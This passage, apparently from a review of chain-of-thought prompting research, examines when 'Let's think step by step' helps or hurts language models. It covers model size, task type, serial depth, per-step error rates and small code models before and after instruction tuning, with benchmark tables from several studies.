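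The proof results don't establish a minimum size either. For proofs by cases, Hsiao and Dutta report a gap between 0.77 and 1.1 billion parameters, because GPT-2 Large scored 0% and an OpenELM model with 1.1 billion scored 53%. But an OpenELM model with only 0.27 billion scored 41%. For proof by contradiction, they report a gap between 1.5 and 1.6 billion, because GPT-2 XL scored 0% and an instruction-tuned Stable LM 2 scored 22%. But an instruction-tuned OpenELM model with 0.27 billion scored 11%. The zeros look like a weakness of GPT-2, which could also fit only three worked examples into its input, while the other models got eight. On the simplest kinds of proof, every model scored above 95%.

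Hsiao and Dutta measured how well models perform with few-shot CoT but did not collect direct answers for comparison, so a model above their threshold might still gain nothing from CoT.

### Recent models with 2 to 14 billion parameters

A more recent study comes closer to repeating the 2022 comparison. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wanted to know whether it helps to tell a model that it is, say, an expert mathematician. For comparison, they also gave 20 models the plain question, with and without "Let's think step by step". Fifteen of them are open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. These are their scores on GSM8K, in percent:

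| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain question | Zero-shot CoT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 | 87.7 | 87.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 86.6 | 87.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 86.2 | 85.2 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 77.3 | 78.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 84.9 | 84.4 | −0.5 |
| Granite 3.2 | 8 | 75.5 | 77.3 | +1.8 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 79.9 | 80.4 | +0.5 |
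| Mistral | 7 | 34.3 | 42.4 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 84.5 | 84.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 71.6 | 73.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 77.6 | 78.4 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 61.6 | 62.6 | +1.0 |
| Granite 3.2 | 2 | 59.9 | 63.8 | +4.0 |
| Granite 3.3 | 2 | 64.4 | 69.5 | +5.2 |

Eleven of the fifteen models improved, but the median gain was only 1 point. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests. If each pair of scores came from separate samples of 1,319 questions, only the gains of Mistral and the two small Granite models would be statistically significant at the 5% level. No model lost more than 1 point, so there is no sign on this benchmark that the sentence seriously harms small models.

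The gains are so small because the recent models almost certainly worked through the problems in writing without being told to think step by step. The plain prompt in the 2026 study did not even ask them to give only the answer. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, scored 62% in the plain column, whereas PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 12.5% when it had to answer directly.

The results are less orderly on other benchmarks. On AQUA-RAT, the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 rose from 29.5% to 41.7%, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 55.9% to 51.6%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, the smallest Gemma 2 dropped from 77.2% to 26.8% and Llama 3.2 rose from 30.2% to 58.6%. Both of the low OpenBookQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program often had to pick out the first letter that looked like an answer, so some of these changes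 probably come from misread replies.

### Why the required size fell

Even in 2022, parameter count was a poor guide to how much chain-of-thought prompting would help. The same worked examples raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 20.3 points at 62 billion parameters, but raised LaMDA's by only 2.5 points at 68 billion and 7.8 at 137 billion. Something other than size, most likely training, made the difference between these two Google models.

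Developers have since trained small models on more and better text. Comparing GPT-2 XL with Stable LM 2 therefore means comparing training from 2019 with training from 2024. The developers of SmolLM2, another model family in Hsiao and Dutta's study, trained it partly on web pages and Python code selected for their educational value.

Instruction tuning is another reason. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, it apparently more than doubled davinci's gain but did not help the smaller models, probably because their arithmetic was too weak. Recent models of that size do not have that problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* used only instruction-tuned models because base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction in early trials.

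Worked solutions in the training data probably matter too. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* suggests that recent models were trained on so many of them that they no longer need examples in the prompt. The study did not test this hypothesis by varying the training data.

Hsiao and Dutta ran a small test of that kind. They trained six models, none with more than 355 million parameters, on 1,800 worked proofs, then gave them new questions without examples. An instruction-tuned SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters rose from 3% to 42% on proof by contradiction, nearly double the score of the instruction-tuned Stable LM 2, which is twelve times its size. But the base version of that SmolLM2 fell from 3% to 0% on proof by contradiction and from 19% to 0% on proof by cases. Training on worked solutions can make up for small size on a narrow task, but not reliably.

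Small models sometimes learn from worked solutions produced by larger models, a practice known as distillation. The instruction-tuned Stable LM 2 learned partly from SlimOrca, a collection of reasoning produced with GPT-4, and from MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions. This material may have helped with its proofs, but nobody has compared the model with an otherwise identical version trained without it. The material can't explain the 43.0% on CommonsenseQA, because that score belongs to the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned.

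### Which models gain most

If a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a prompt to think step by step, we might expect stronger models to gain more. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 questions about data from wearable devices. Each question had ten options and came with up to 500 days of one person's measurements, such as heart rate and hours of sleep. Each model got two prompts that differed only in the closing instruction, which was either to think step by step or to reply with a single letter. Thinking step by step raised the scores of the six proprietary models by 12.2 points on average (range 1.6 to 19.6). The eight open models, most of them much weaker, gained 2.7 points on average (range −0.8 to 6.8).

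The open models had plenty of room to improve, since seven of the eight scored between 18% and 27% with direct answers and guessing would score 10%. Reasoning changed how they answered but didn't make them much more accurate. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters chose the same letter in 51.5% of its direct answers. With reasoning, it chose any one letter at most 13.5% of the time, but its accuracy only rose from 17.9% to 19.6%. Calculating over hundreds of days of data was hard even for much stronger models. GPT-5.4's score rose from 51.2% to 71.3% when Lee and colleagues let it run Python code.

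But the gain did not rise steadily with ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, gained the least of the proprietary models, rising from 71.3% to 72.9%, perhaps because it also did hidden reasoning before its direct answers. Among the open models, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gained 2.0 points, while Gemma 4, with 26 billion, gained 6.8.

In *Break the Chain*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that smaller models benefit more. They tested three sizes of Qwen1.5, an earlier version of Qwen2.5, but did not clearly compare CoT with direct answers. Their baseline was apparently "Let's think step by step", although one passage describes it as the question followed by "The answer is". They compared it with prompts that encourage shortcuts, such as "Let's quickly conclude the answer without showing step-by-step reasoning." The table gives average accuracy in percent, with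 the baseline first and the quick prompt second.

| Parameters (billions) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 39.4, 40.0 | 57.6, 55.1 | 33.0, 30.7 |
| 14 | 63.3, 72.0 | 74.4, 75.7 | 53.5, 55.8 |
| 72 | 65.3, 76.0 | 79.1, 79.9 | 60.2, 63.4 |

The smallest model scored 2 to 3 points higher with the baseline on common sense and logic, and about the same on arithmetic. The largest model scored lower with the baseline on all three, by almost 11 points on arithmetic. If the baseline is the step-by-step prompt, its disadvantage against a quick answer disappears as models get smaller. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison with direct answers would be.

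Truncation may explain much of the pattern. The 72-billion-parameter model scored only 29.0% on GSM8K with the baseline, against 54.1% with the quick prompt. ChatGPT scored 32.7% with the baseline and 74.6% with worked examples. These baseline scores are suspiciously low, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some replies hit the length limit before finishing their reasoning. If larger models wrote longer solutions, the limit would have lowered their scores more.

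Both findings could still be right, because the gain may rise with ability and then fall. The prompt helps little when a problem is far too hard for the model, or when the model already reasons without being asked or gets most questions right. The wearable-device questions were too hard for most open models. GSM8K is now easy for many models of similar size, and the weaker ones have more to gain on it. In Khan and colleagues' results, the five models with 2 or 3 billion parameters gained 2.6 points on average, and the four with 12 to 14 billion gained 0.3. The size of this difference is uncertain because some models may have reasoned more than others under the plain prompt.

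## Which tasks gain, and why

The gain from thinking step by step depends at least as much on the task as on the model. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons in which one model answered the same questions both ways. Some comparisons used worked examples in the prompt, and others used only an instruction. Where a paper tried several prompts, the survey used the best result for each method.

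Chain-of-thought prompting produced average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Symbolic tasks include sorting words and tracking a coin through a series of flips. On all other tasks, including translation and commonsense questions, accuracy averaged 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it, a gain of 0.7 points. Some tasks in this last group had larger gains, and several of those involved counting or logic. One was a navigation puzzle solved by counting steps.

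Researchers mostly try chain-of-thought where they expect it to help, so the true average gains may be lower than published comparisons suggest, and even the 0.7 points for other tasks may be too high.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, using a zero-shot prompt modeled on Kojima and colleagues' and a prompt that asked for the answer alone. This was a requested baseline, but the models seem to have respected it. In direct replies, the answer began on average within the first 70 characters or so, while replies with reasoning usually ran to several hundred characters before the answer. These are the averages across the 14 models, in percent:

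| Kind of task | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

"Soft" reasoning covers problems in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference. Its average gain is small, but individual results vary widely. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy on short murder mysteries rose from 70.8% to 87.6%, while Microsoft's Phi-3 Small fell from 61.6% to 47.2% on problems about assigning people to jobs.

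Some tasks other than mathematical and symbolic ones also benefit. The other three categories contain 13 datasets, which makes 182 pairs of model and dataset. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of those pairs, after a strict correction for multiple testing. But 26 of the 59 came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which both contain a good deal of mathematics.

### The equals-sign test

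To find out where the MMLU gain came from, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. About one in ten contained one. The researchers attribute up to 95% of the gain to these questions.

That figure is near the top of a wide range. Questions with an equals sign accounted for 94% of the gain for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and all of it for Qwen2 with 7 billion. But the median across the 14 models was about 62%, and the share for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was only 10%. Perhaps weak models tend to favor one letter when they answer without reasoning first, as Llama 3.2 did on the wearable-device questions, and any reasoning stops this.

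For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, questions with an equals sign made up only 9.6% of MMLU but contributed 2.9 of the 5.5 points gained from chain-of-thought prompting, so accuracy must have risen by about 30 points on those questions and about 3 on the rest.

The equals-sign test can't predict which questions will benefit, because it depends on what the model wrote. A question can count as mathematical simply because the model used an equation to answer it.

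### Planning and calculating

Solving a word problem involves deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps by having models first write a plan as a short Python program. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. A correct program would divide 48 by 1.2.

The model then either answered at once or worked through its program in writing. In a third version, a computer ran the program. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of Llama 3.1. GSM8K-Hard contains problems like those in GSM8K but with larger numbers. All the prompts included worked examples, so the CoT row is few-shot CoT.

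| Method | GSM8K, 8 billion | GSM8K-Hard, 8 billion | GSM8K, 70 billion | GSM8K-Hard, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 4.4 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6 | 5.5 | 42.2 | 15.8 |
| Plan, then written working | 78.7 | 32.4 | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| CoT | 86.4 | 32.4 | 96.1 | 47.8 |
| Plan, then Python | 80.3 | 57.9 | 94.4 | 68.0 |

A plan alone barely helped. Running the smaller model's programs gave the correct answer 80% of the time, but the model could not carry them out itself without writing down the intermediate results. On ordinary GSM8K problems, CoT without a separate plan scored higher than running the program in Python. With larger numbers, CoT fell far behind because the model made arithmetic mistakes.

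The results for logic are less clear. On a set of simple deductions with three possible answers, the smaller model scored 23.0% directly, 55.8% with a plan but no working, and 73.0% with CoT. The plan alone accounted for more than half of the improvement. However, the direct score is well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the plan may have corrected a bias toward one answer as well as helping with the logic.

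### Mathematics against exam questions

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, limited direct answers more strictly. In most tests, the evaluator cut them off after 32 tokens, or 64 for MATH, to keep the model from working the problem out in writing. Replies with reasoning could run to 2,048 tokens. Three instruction-tuned models answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. In a fifth test, on programming, reasoning made the smallest model perform much worse. The table gives accuracy in percent with direct answers, then with CoT, and the CoT gain in parentheses.

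| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |

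Kurtulush had publicly registered the hypotheses in May 2026, after seeing some of the smallest model's scores but before analyzing the rest. As predicted, all three models made large gains in mathematics with reasoning. Kurtulush had also predicted that reasoning would lower MMLU scores, but all three models scored slightly higher with it. Only the 7-billion-parameter model's gain was statistically significant. On ARC-Challenge, reasoning corrected 39 of that model's answers and made 39 correct ones wrong.

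The 32-token limit does not fully rule out written reasoning, because a short sum such as "11 + 5 = 16, 16 / 8 = 2" fits within it. It may also lower the score of a model that starts to explain its answer and is cut off before giving it. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its gains on GSM8K were similar, at 67 points in Sprague and colleagues' tests and 60 in Kurtulush's, but on MATH they were 33 and 59. Its direct score on MATH was 13.8% in the first study and 4.7% in the second, so the prompt, the token limit or the choice of questions made a considerable difference.

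Models may also have seen these benchmarks in training. If they had memorized GSM8K answers, changing the names and numbers in the problems should have made their direct answers much less accurate. Kurtulush repeated the test with such changes, and the gains stayed between 59 and 66 points. There was no similar check for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. If models remember some of those answers, their direct scores are too high and the gain from reasoning looks too small. The largest model also had only 5.5 points left to gain on ARC-Challenge.

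### Steps that have to wait

The usual explanation for these differences is serial depth, the number of steps in a problem that must be done in order because each depends on the result of the one before. Counting how many of fifty listed ages are over 60 takes fifty comparisons, none of which depends on another. But following a ball hidden under one of several cups through fifty swaps has to be done in order, because the effect of each swap depends on where the ball was just before it.

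A transformer can make many comparisons at once because each layer processes all the input tokens together. But when one calculation depends on the result of another, it generally has to wait for a later layer. Kurtulush's three models have 28, 32 and 64 layers, and a single step of arithmetic may take several of them. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next token.

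*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* compares transformers to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks where order matters, such as combining a series of rearrangements or repeatedly squaring a number, especially in networks with few layers.

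For real benchmarks, the best evidence comes from sorting problems by length. Kurtulush estimated serial depth from the number of calculator steps in GSM8K's reference solutions and the number of equations in MATH problems. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, in percent:

| Estimated steps | GSM8K questions | Direct | CoT | MATH questions | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
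| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 231 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 336 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 175 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 | 52 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, accuracy on direct answers falls sharply as problems get longer, while accuracy with reasoning falls by only about 5 points, as the serial-depth explanation predicts. The gain from reasoning grows from 44 points on the shortest problems to 86 on the longest, although the last figure is based on only 14 questions.

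Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, varied the number of steps a model could take. On problems that require a running total, accuracy stayed flat while the limit was too low for the problem and improved as the limit approached the number of steps required. They also deleted early steps from written solutions to GSM8K problems. A model that only had to read the answer off the remaining text still got nearly everything right, but one that had to solve the problem again from the damaged solution did much worse.

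### How far the explanation reaches

The labels for serial depth are rough. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed almost half of the school problems labeled one-step when it answered directly, and a model that strong should do better even without writing out its reasoning. Either the labels undercount the steps or the short replies reduced its score.

For MMLU and ARC-Challenge there was nothing to count, so Kurtulush gave every question a depth of one, which assumes that the questions are shallow rather than showing it. To check the labels that Kurtulush had assigned to whole benchmarks, a separate language model classified each question by problem type. Agreement was 0.293, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the planned minimum of 0.7. Its classifications matched the label on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions.

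The theorem that inspired the study does not apply to its results either. It holds that a transformer answering immediately must fail at certain chains of operations, but only if the prompt is long enough. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the required length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The test prompts had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush acknowledges this and treats the theorem as a source of ideas, so the evidence for serial depth comes from the measurements.

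Those measurements can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from that of more computation, because a model that writes more also computes more. Wei and colleagues' test with rows of dots suggests that extra tokens do little by themselves, at least in models not trained to use them.

### What each step costs

Every written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If a model needs k steps and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

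CoT accuracy = pᵏ

Reasoning helps when pᵏ is greater than d, the model's direct accuracy.

If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its CoT accuracy is 65.6%. CoT then raises accuracy by almost 49 points for a model that would get 17% right directly, and lowers it by more than 14 points for one that would get 80% right. Both starting points are realistic, since the smaller Qwen2.5 scored 16.8% directly on MATH and Llama 3.1 scored 82.2% on ARC-Challenge.

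The table gives the accuracy per step at which reasoning breaks even, in percent:

| Direct accuracy | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 47 | 69 |
| 20 | 45 | 67 | 82 |
| 50 | 71 | 84 | 92 |
| 80 | 89 | 95 | 97 |
| 95 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Even quite unreliable reasoning can help a model that rarely gets a problem right when it answers directly, but a model that nearly always gets it right needs almost flawless steps to benefit. The columns don't predict what happens as problems get longer, because direct accuracy usually falls too. In the Qwen2.5 results, it fell much faster than accuracy with reasoning.

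It follows that a capability threshold belongs to a model and a task together. No single level of ability could mark the point where reasoning starts to help, since both p and d change from one task to the next. Sprague and colleagues' results for individual models make this concrete. The table gives their zero-shot CoT gains in percentage points:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | CommonsenseQA |
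|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | +22.7 | +0.2 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +49.0 | +6.3 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +66.9 | +33.4 | +17.2 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | +48.6 | +41.6 | +24.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | +37.0 | +38.1 | +20.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +33.9 | +29.2 | +26.7 | +0.8 |

Llama 2 is clearly capable enough to benefit from step-by-step prompting on GSM8K, but it gains almost nothing on MATH, where it gets only 4% right with either prompt. Testing it on just one of these benchmarks would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

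The table also supports the idea that the gain rises with ability and then falls. A better model makes fewer mistakes per step, which raises p, but it also answers more questions correctly without reasoning, which raises d. On GSM8K the gain peaks at Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains half as much because it already gets 62% right directly. On MATH, which is harder, the peak comes at 70 billion parameters. No such pattern appears on CommonsenseQA, where even the strongest models gain almost nothing. (The drop of 6.4 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 may not be a failure of reasoning at all. The scoring program could not find an answer in 8.6% of its replies with reasoning, compared with 1.1% of its direct answers.)

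### Whether errors really multiply

The step-error model assumes that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, which seems too pessimistic for exam questions. Llama 3.1 scored 73.6% on GSM8K with reasoning, or about 93% per step if a typical problem takes four steps. At that rate, four steps of reasoning should have lowered its ARC-Challenge score from 82% to about 74%, but the score rose to 85.5%. A model that can already answer a question about which gas plants absorb can make an error in its reasoning and still pick the right option, so the answer doesn't depend on every sentence the model writes.

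Arithmetic is a fairer test. Kurtulush's CoT scores are nearly flat as problems get longer, but on GSM8K this doesn't rule out errors multiplying from step to step. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 97.9% of one-step problems right. If that is its accuracy per step, it should score about 95% on problems with two or three steps and 90% on those with five. It scored 94.8% on problems with two or three steps and 91.5% on those with four to six. For seven steps the prediction is 86%, or 12 of the 14 longest problems, and the model solved 13. Errors may well multiply on GSM8K, but the model is so accurate at each step and the problems are so short that the effect is small.

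The simple version does not fit the MATH results. An accuracy of 88.3% per step would mean 54% on five-step problems, but the model scored 85.1% on problems with four to six steps. The results fit better if the model fails on about 11% of problems whatever their length, perhaps because it doesn't know the method, and each step then adds a risk of about 1%. This is only a plausible reading, because two adjustable numbers can fit four data points fairly easily. It suggests that the number of equations explains little of why a competition problem is hard.

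Even with written reasoning, accuracy can fall sharply when a problem requires a much longer chain of steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked models to turn one ordering of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighboring items. A puzzle's depth was the smallest number of swaps that would solve it. With written reasoning, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

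Accuracy falls even faster than the step-error model predicts. If the error rate per step were constant, the 78% accuracy at depth 10 would drop to 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. Guo and colleagues got a significantly better fit by letting the error rate grow from about 2% at the start to about 5% at step 30. They suggest that the language model's attention to the current state becomes more diffuse as the text gets longer, though their evidence is correlational.

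Across twelve models, accuracy dropped to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so at 19 or 20, and those with 70 or 72 billion at 28. These depths are not capability thresholds, since the study did not compare reasoning with direct answers, but they help explain why errors hardly accumulate on GSM8K, whose problems usually take two to eight steps.

### How finely to divide a problem

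The number of steps also depends on how finely the model divides the problem. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 7. A model can add one number at a time, in six steps, or it can first add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10, then add the rest to get 28. The second solution has fewer steps where the model could make a mistake, but each step is harder.

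Their formula extends the step-error model to include this trade-off. For a problem with T operations that a model solves in N steps,

accuracy = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

M measures how many operations the model can handle in a single step, so a stronger model has a larger M. The term T/(NM) is the chance of getting a step's answer wrong, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. T/C is the chance of setting up the step wrongly, for instance by miscopying a number. C depends on the difficulty of the model's training problems, and α is a constant.

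Take a problem with 12 operations, a 3% chance of setting up each step wrongly, and α equal to 1. The formula gives these accuracies in percent:

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (M = 15) | 19 | 34 | 36 | 35 | 30 |
| Stronger (M = 40) | 68 | 68 | 65 | 61 | 51 |

If a single step counts as a direct answer, the weaker model gains 17 points from taking four steps, and the stronger one loses 3. Both models do worse when the problem is divided into 12 tiny steps than into four. The stronger model does best with fewer steps than the weaker one.

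Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 very hard MATH problems. The length with the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, this length also increased with problem difficulty. Thirty problems per model is a small sample. A model may also write a long solution because it is already struggling, so the extra length may not cause the failure.

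Their experiment with a small model trained only on addition avoids that problem because they could set the length of its solutions. On sums with 24 additions, extra steps lowered its accuracy from 96% with 5 steps to 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The formula doesn't fully account for this drop. At the error rate per step implied by the 5-step solutions, the model should still have scored 82% with 24 steps, and the smaller steps should have been easier. The model apparently made more errors per step in longer solutions, as GPT-4o did on the swapping puzzles.

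Other work agrees on the general pattern but not on its cause. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best reasoning length rises with difficulty in three Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that stronger models need fewer steps, but without Wu and colleagues' assumptions about how errors grow. In its account, a larger model handles more of the problem at once, so it has less left to divide into steps.

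"Let's think step by step" leaves the number of steps up to the model. A poor result with this prompt can therefore mean that the model divided the problem badly, even though it could benefit from reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solutions of the best length scored up to 40 points higher than the longest ones.

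## Small code models before and after instruction tuning

The small models of 2022 got so little arithmetic right that a prompt could hardly make them worse. Programming is a better test of whether step-by-step prompting hurts small models, because some models with fewer than 2 billion parameters now solve most of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. A problem counts as solved only if the model's program passes every test.

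*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, tested two small programming models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), each before and after instruction tuning. The two versions of a model are the same size, so a difference in how they respond should come from the tuning or from the prompt format, because tuned models got the prompt as a chat message and base models got it as plain text.

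The direct prompt contained only the problem and did not ask the model to leave out explanations. The chain-of-thought prompt added one comment above the problem, "# Think step by step before implementing". All models used greedy decoding, and replies, including the program, were limited to 512 tokens. Ghoshal and colleagues tested significance with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems whose outcome changed.

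A direct answer in code generation differs from one in arithmetic because a program is already a series of steps, and a model can store intermediate results in variables as it writes. The comparison here is between writing the code immediately and reasoning about it first.

### A gain before tuning and a loss after it

These are the HumanEval results, in percent. The researchers added larger Qwen models and one version of Meta's CodeLlama to see whether the pattern held.

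| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 1.5 | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 7 | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 14 | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 1.5 | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 7 | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, tuned | 14 | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 1.3 | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
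| DeepSeek-Coder, tuned | 1.3 | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |
| CodeLlama, base | 7 | 31.1 | 24.4 | −6.7 |

The smallest tuned Qwen model went from solving 106 problems to solving 81. A drop that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The paper makes 16 such comparisons without correcting for their number, but this result would still be significant after a correction. The same model lost less on two other sets of programming problems, 3.6 points on MBPP and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench. The MBPP loss would not be significant after a correction, and the LiveCodeBench loss isn't significant even without one.

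The harm disappears in the larger tuned models. With the comment, the 7-billion-parameter model solved one fewer problem and the 14-billion-parameter model solved four more.

The comment hardly affected tuned DeepSeek-Coder. The reported p-value of 0.505 fits six problems lost and three gained, so the comment changed the outcome on only about nine problems. Replies averaged 169 tokens without it and 171 with it. The model seems to have ignored the comment. If so, we can't tell from this result whether reasoning would have hurt it.

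### The base models started too low

The 13.4-point gain of the smallest Qwen base model is less impressive than it looks, because the model solved only 16 problems without the comment. Its developers reported a much higher score for it. The table compares Ghoshal and colleagues' scores with those that *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives for the same base models.

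| Base model | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 9.8 | 23.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 17.7 | 34.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 15.9 | 44.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 9.1 | 6.7 | 34.8 |

Even with the comment, every base model scored well below its published result. Something in the set-up probably lowered their scores, and the comment partly fixed this for Qwen. Length was one problem. Without the comment, 48% of the smallest Qwen base model's replies reached the 512-token limit without a complete block of code, and almost none of those passed. But only 19% of the replies that fit within the limit passed, so there must have been other problems too.

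It's also doubtful that the base model reasoned more. With the comment its replies got shorter, from 317 tokens on average to 253, when a model that thinks in writing before it codes ought to write more. And one of the other comments worked better. Ghoshal and colleagues tried eleven of them, and on half of HumanEval (82 problems) they reported these scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, among others:

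| Comment above the problem | Base (%) | Tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 47.6 |
| Think step by step before implementing | 15.9 | 34.1 |
| Plan your solution before coding | 11.0 | 48.8 |
| Break this problem into sub-problems | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| Keep the solution simple and readable | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| As an expert Python programmer | 8.5 | 56.1 |
| Use type hints throughout | 22.0 | 53.7 |

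All eleven comments raised the base model's score. The best one asks for type hints (labels for whether a variable holds a number, text or another kind of data), a request unrelated to reasoning. The base model apparently benefited from having a comment at all, almost regardless of its content.

The DeepSeek base model's MBPP results appear inconsistent. In the main results, the model scores 29.8% when prompted directly and 27.6% with the step-by-step comment. In the comparison of comments, which uses half of the same problems, it scores 2.0% and 7.2%. Both direct scores could be correct only if the model had solved 58% of the other half, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs or different scoring.

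Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reverses the effect of chain-of-thought on small Qwen models. Their evidence supports the tuned model's loss but not the base model's gain, because only the tuned model had a sound baseline. It scored 64.6% without chain-of-thought, not far below the 70.7% that Hui and colleagues published for it.

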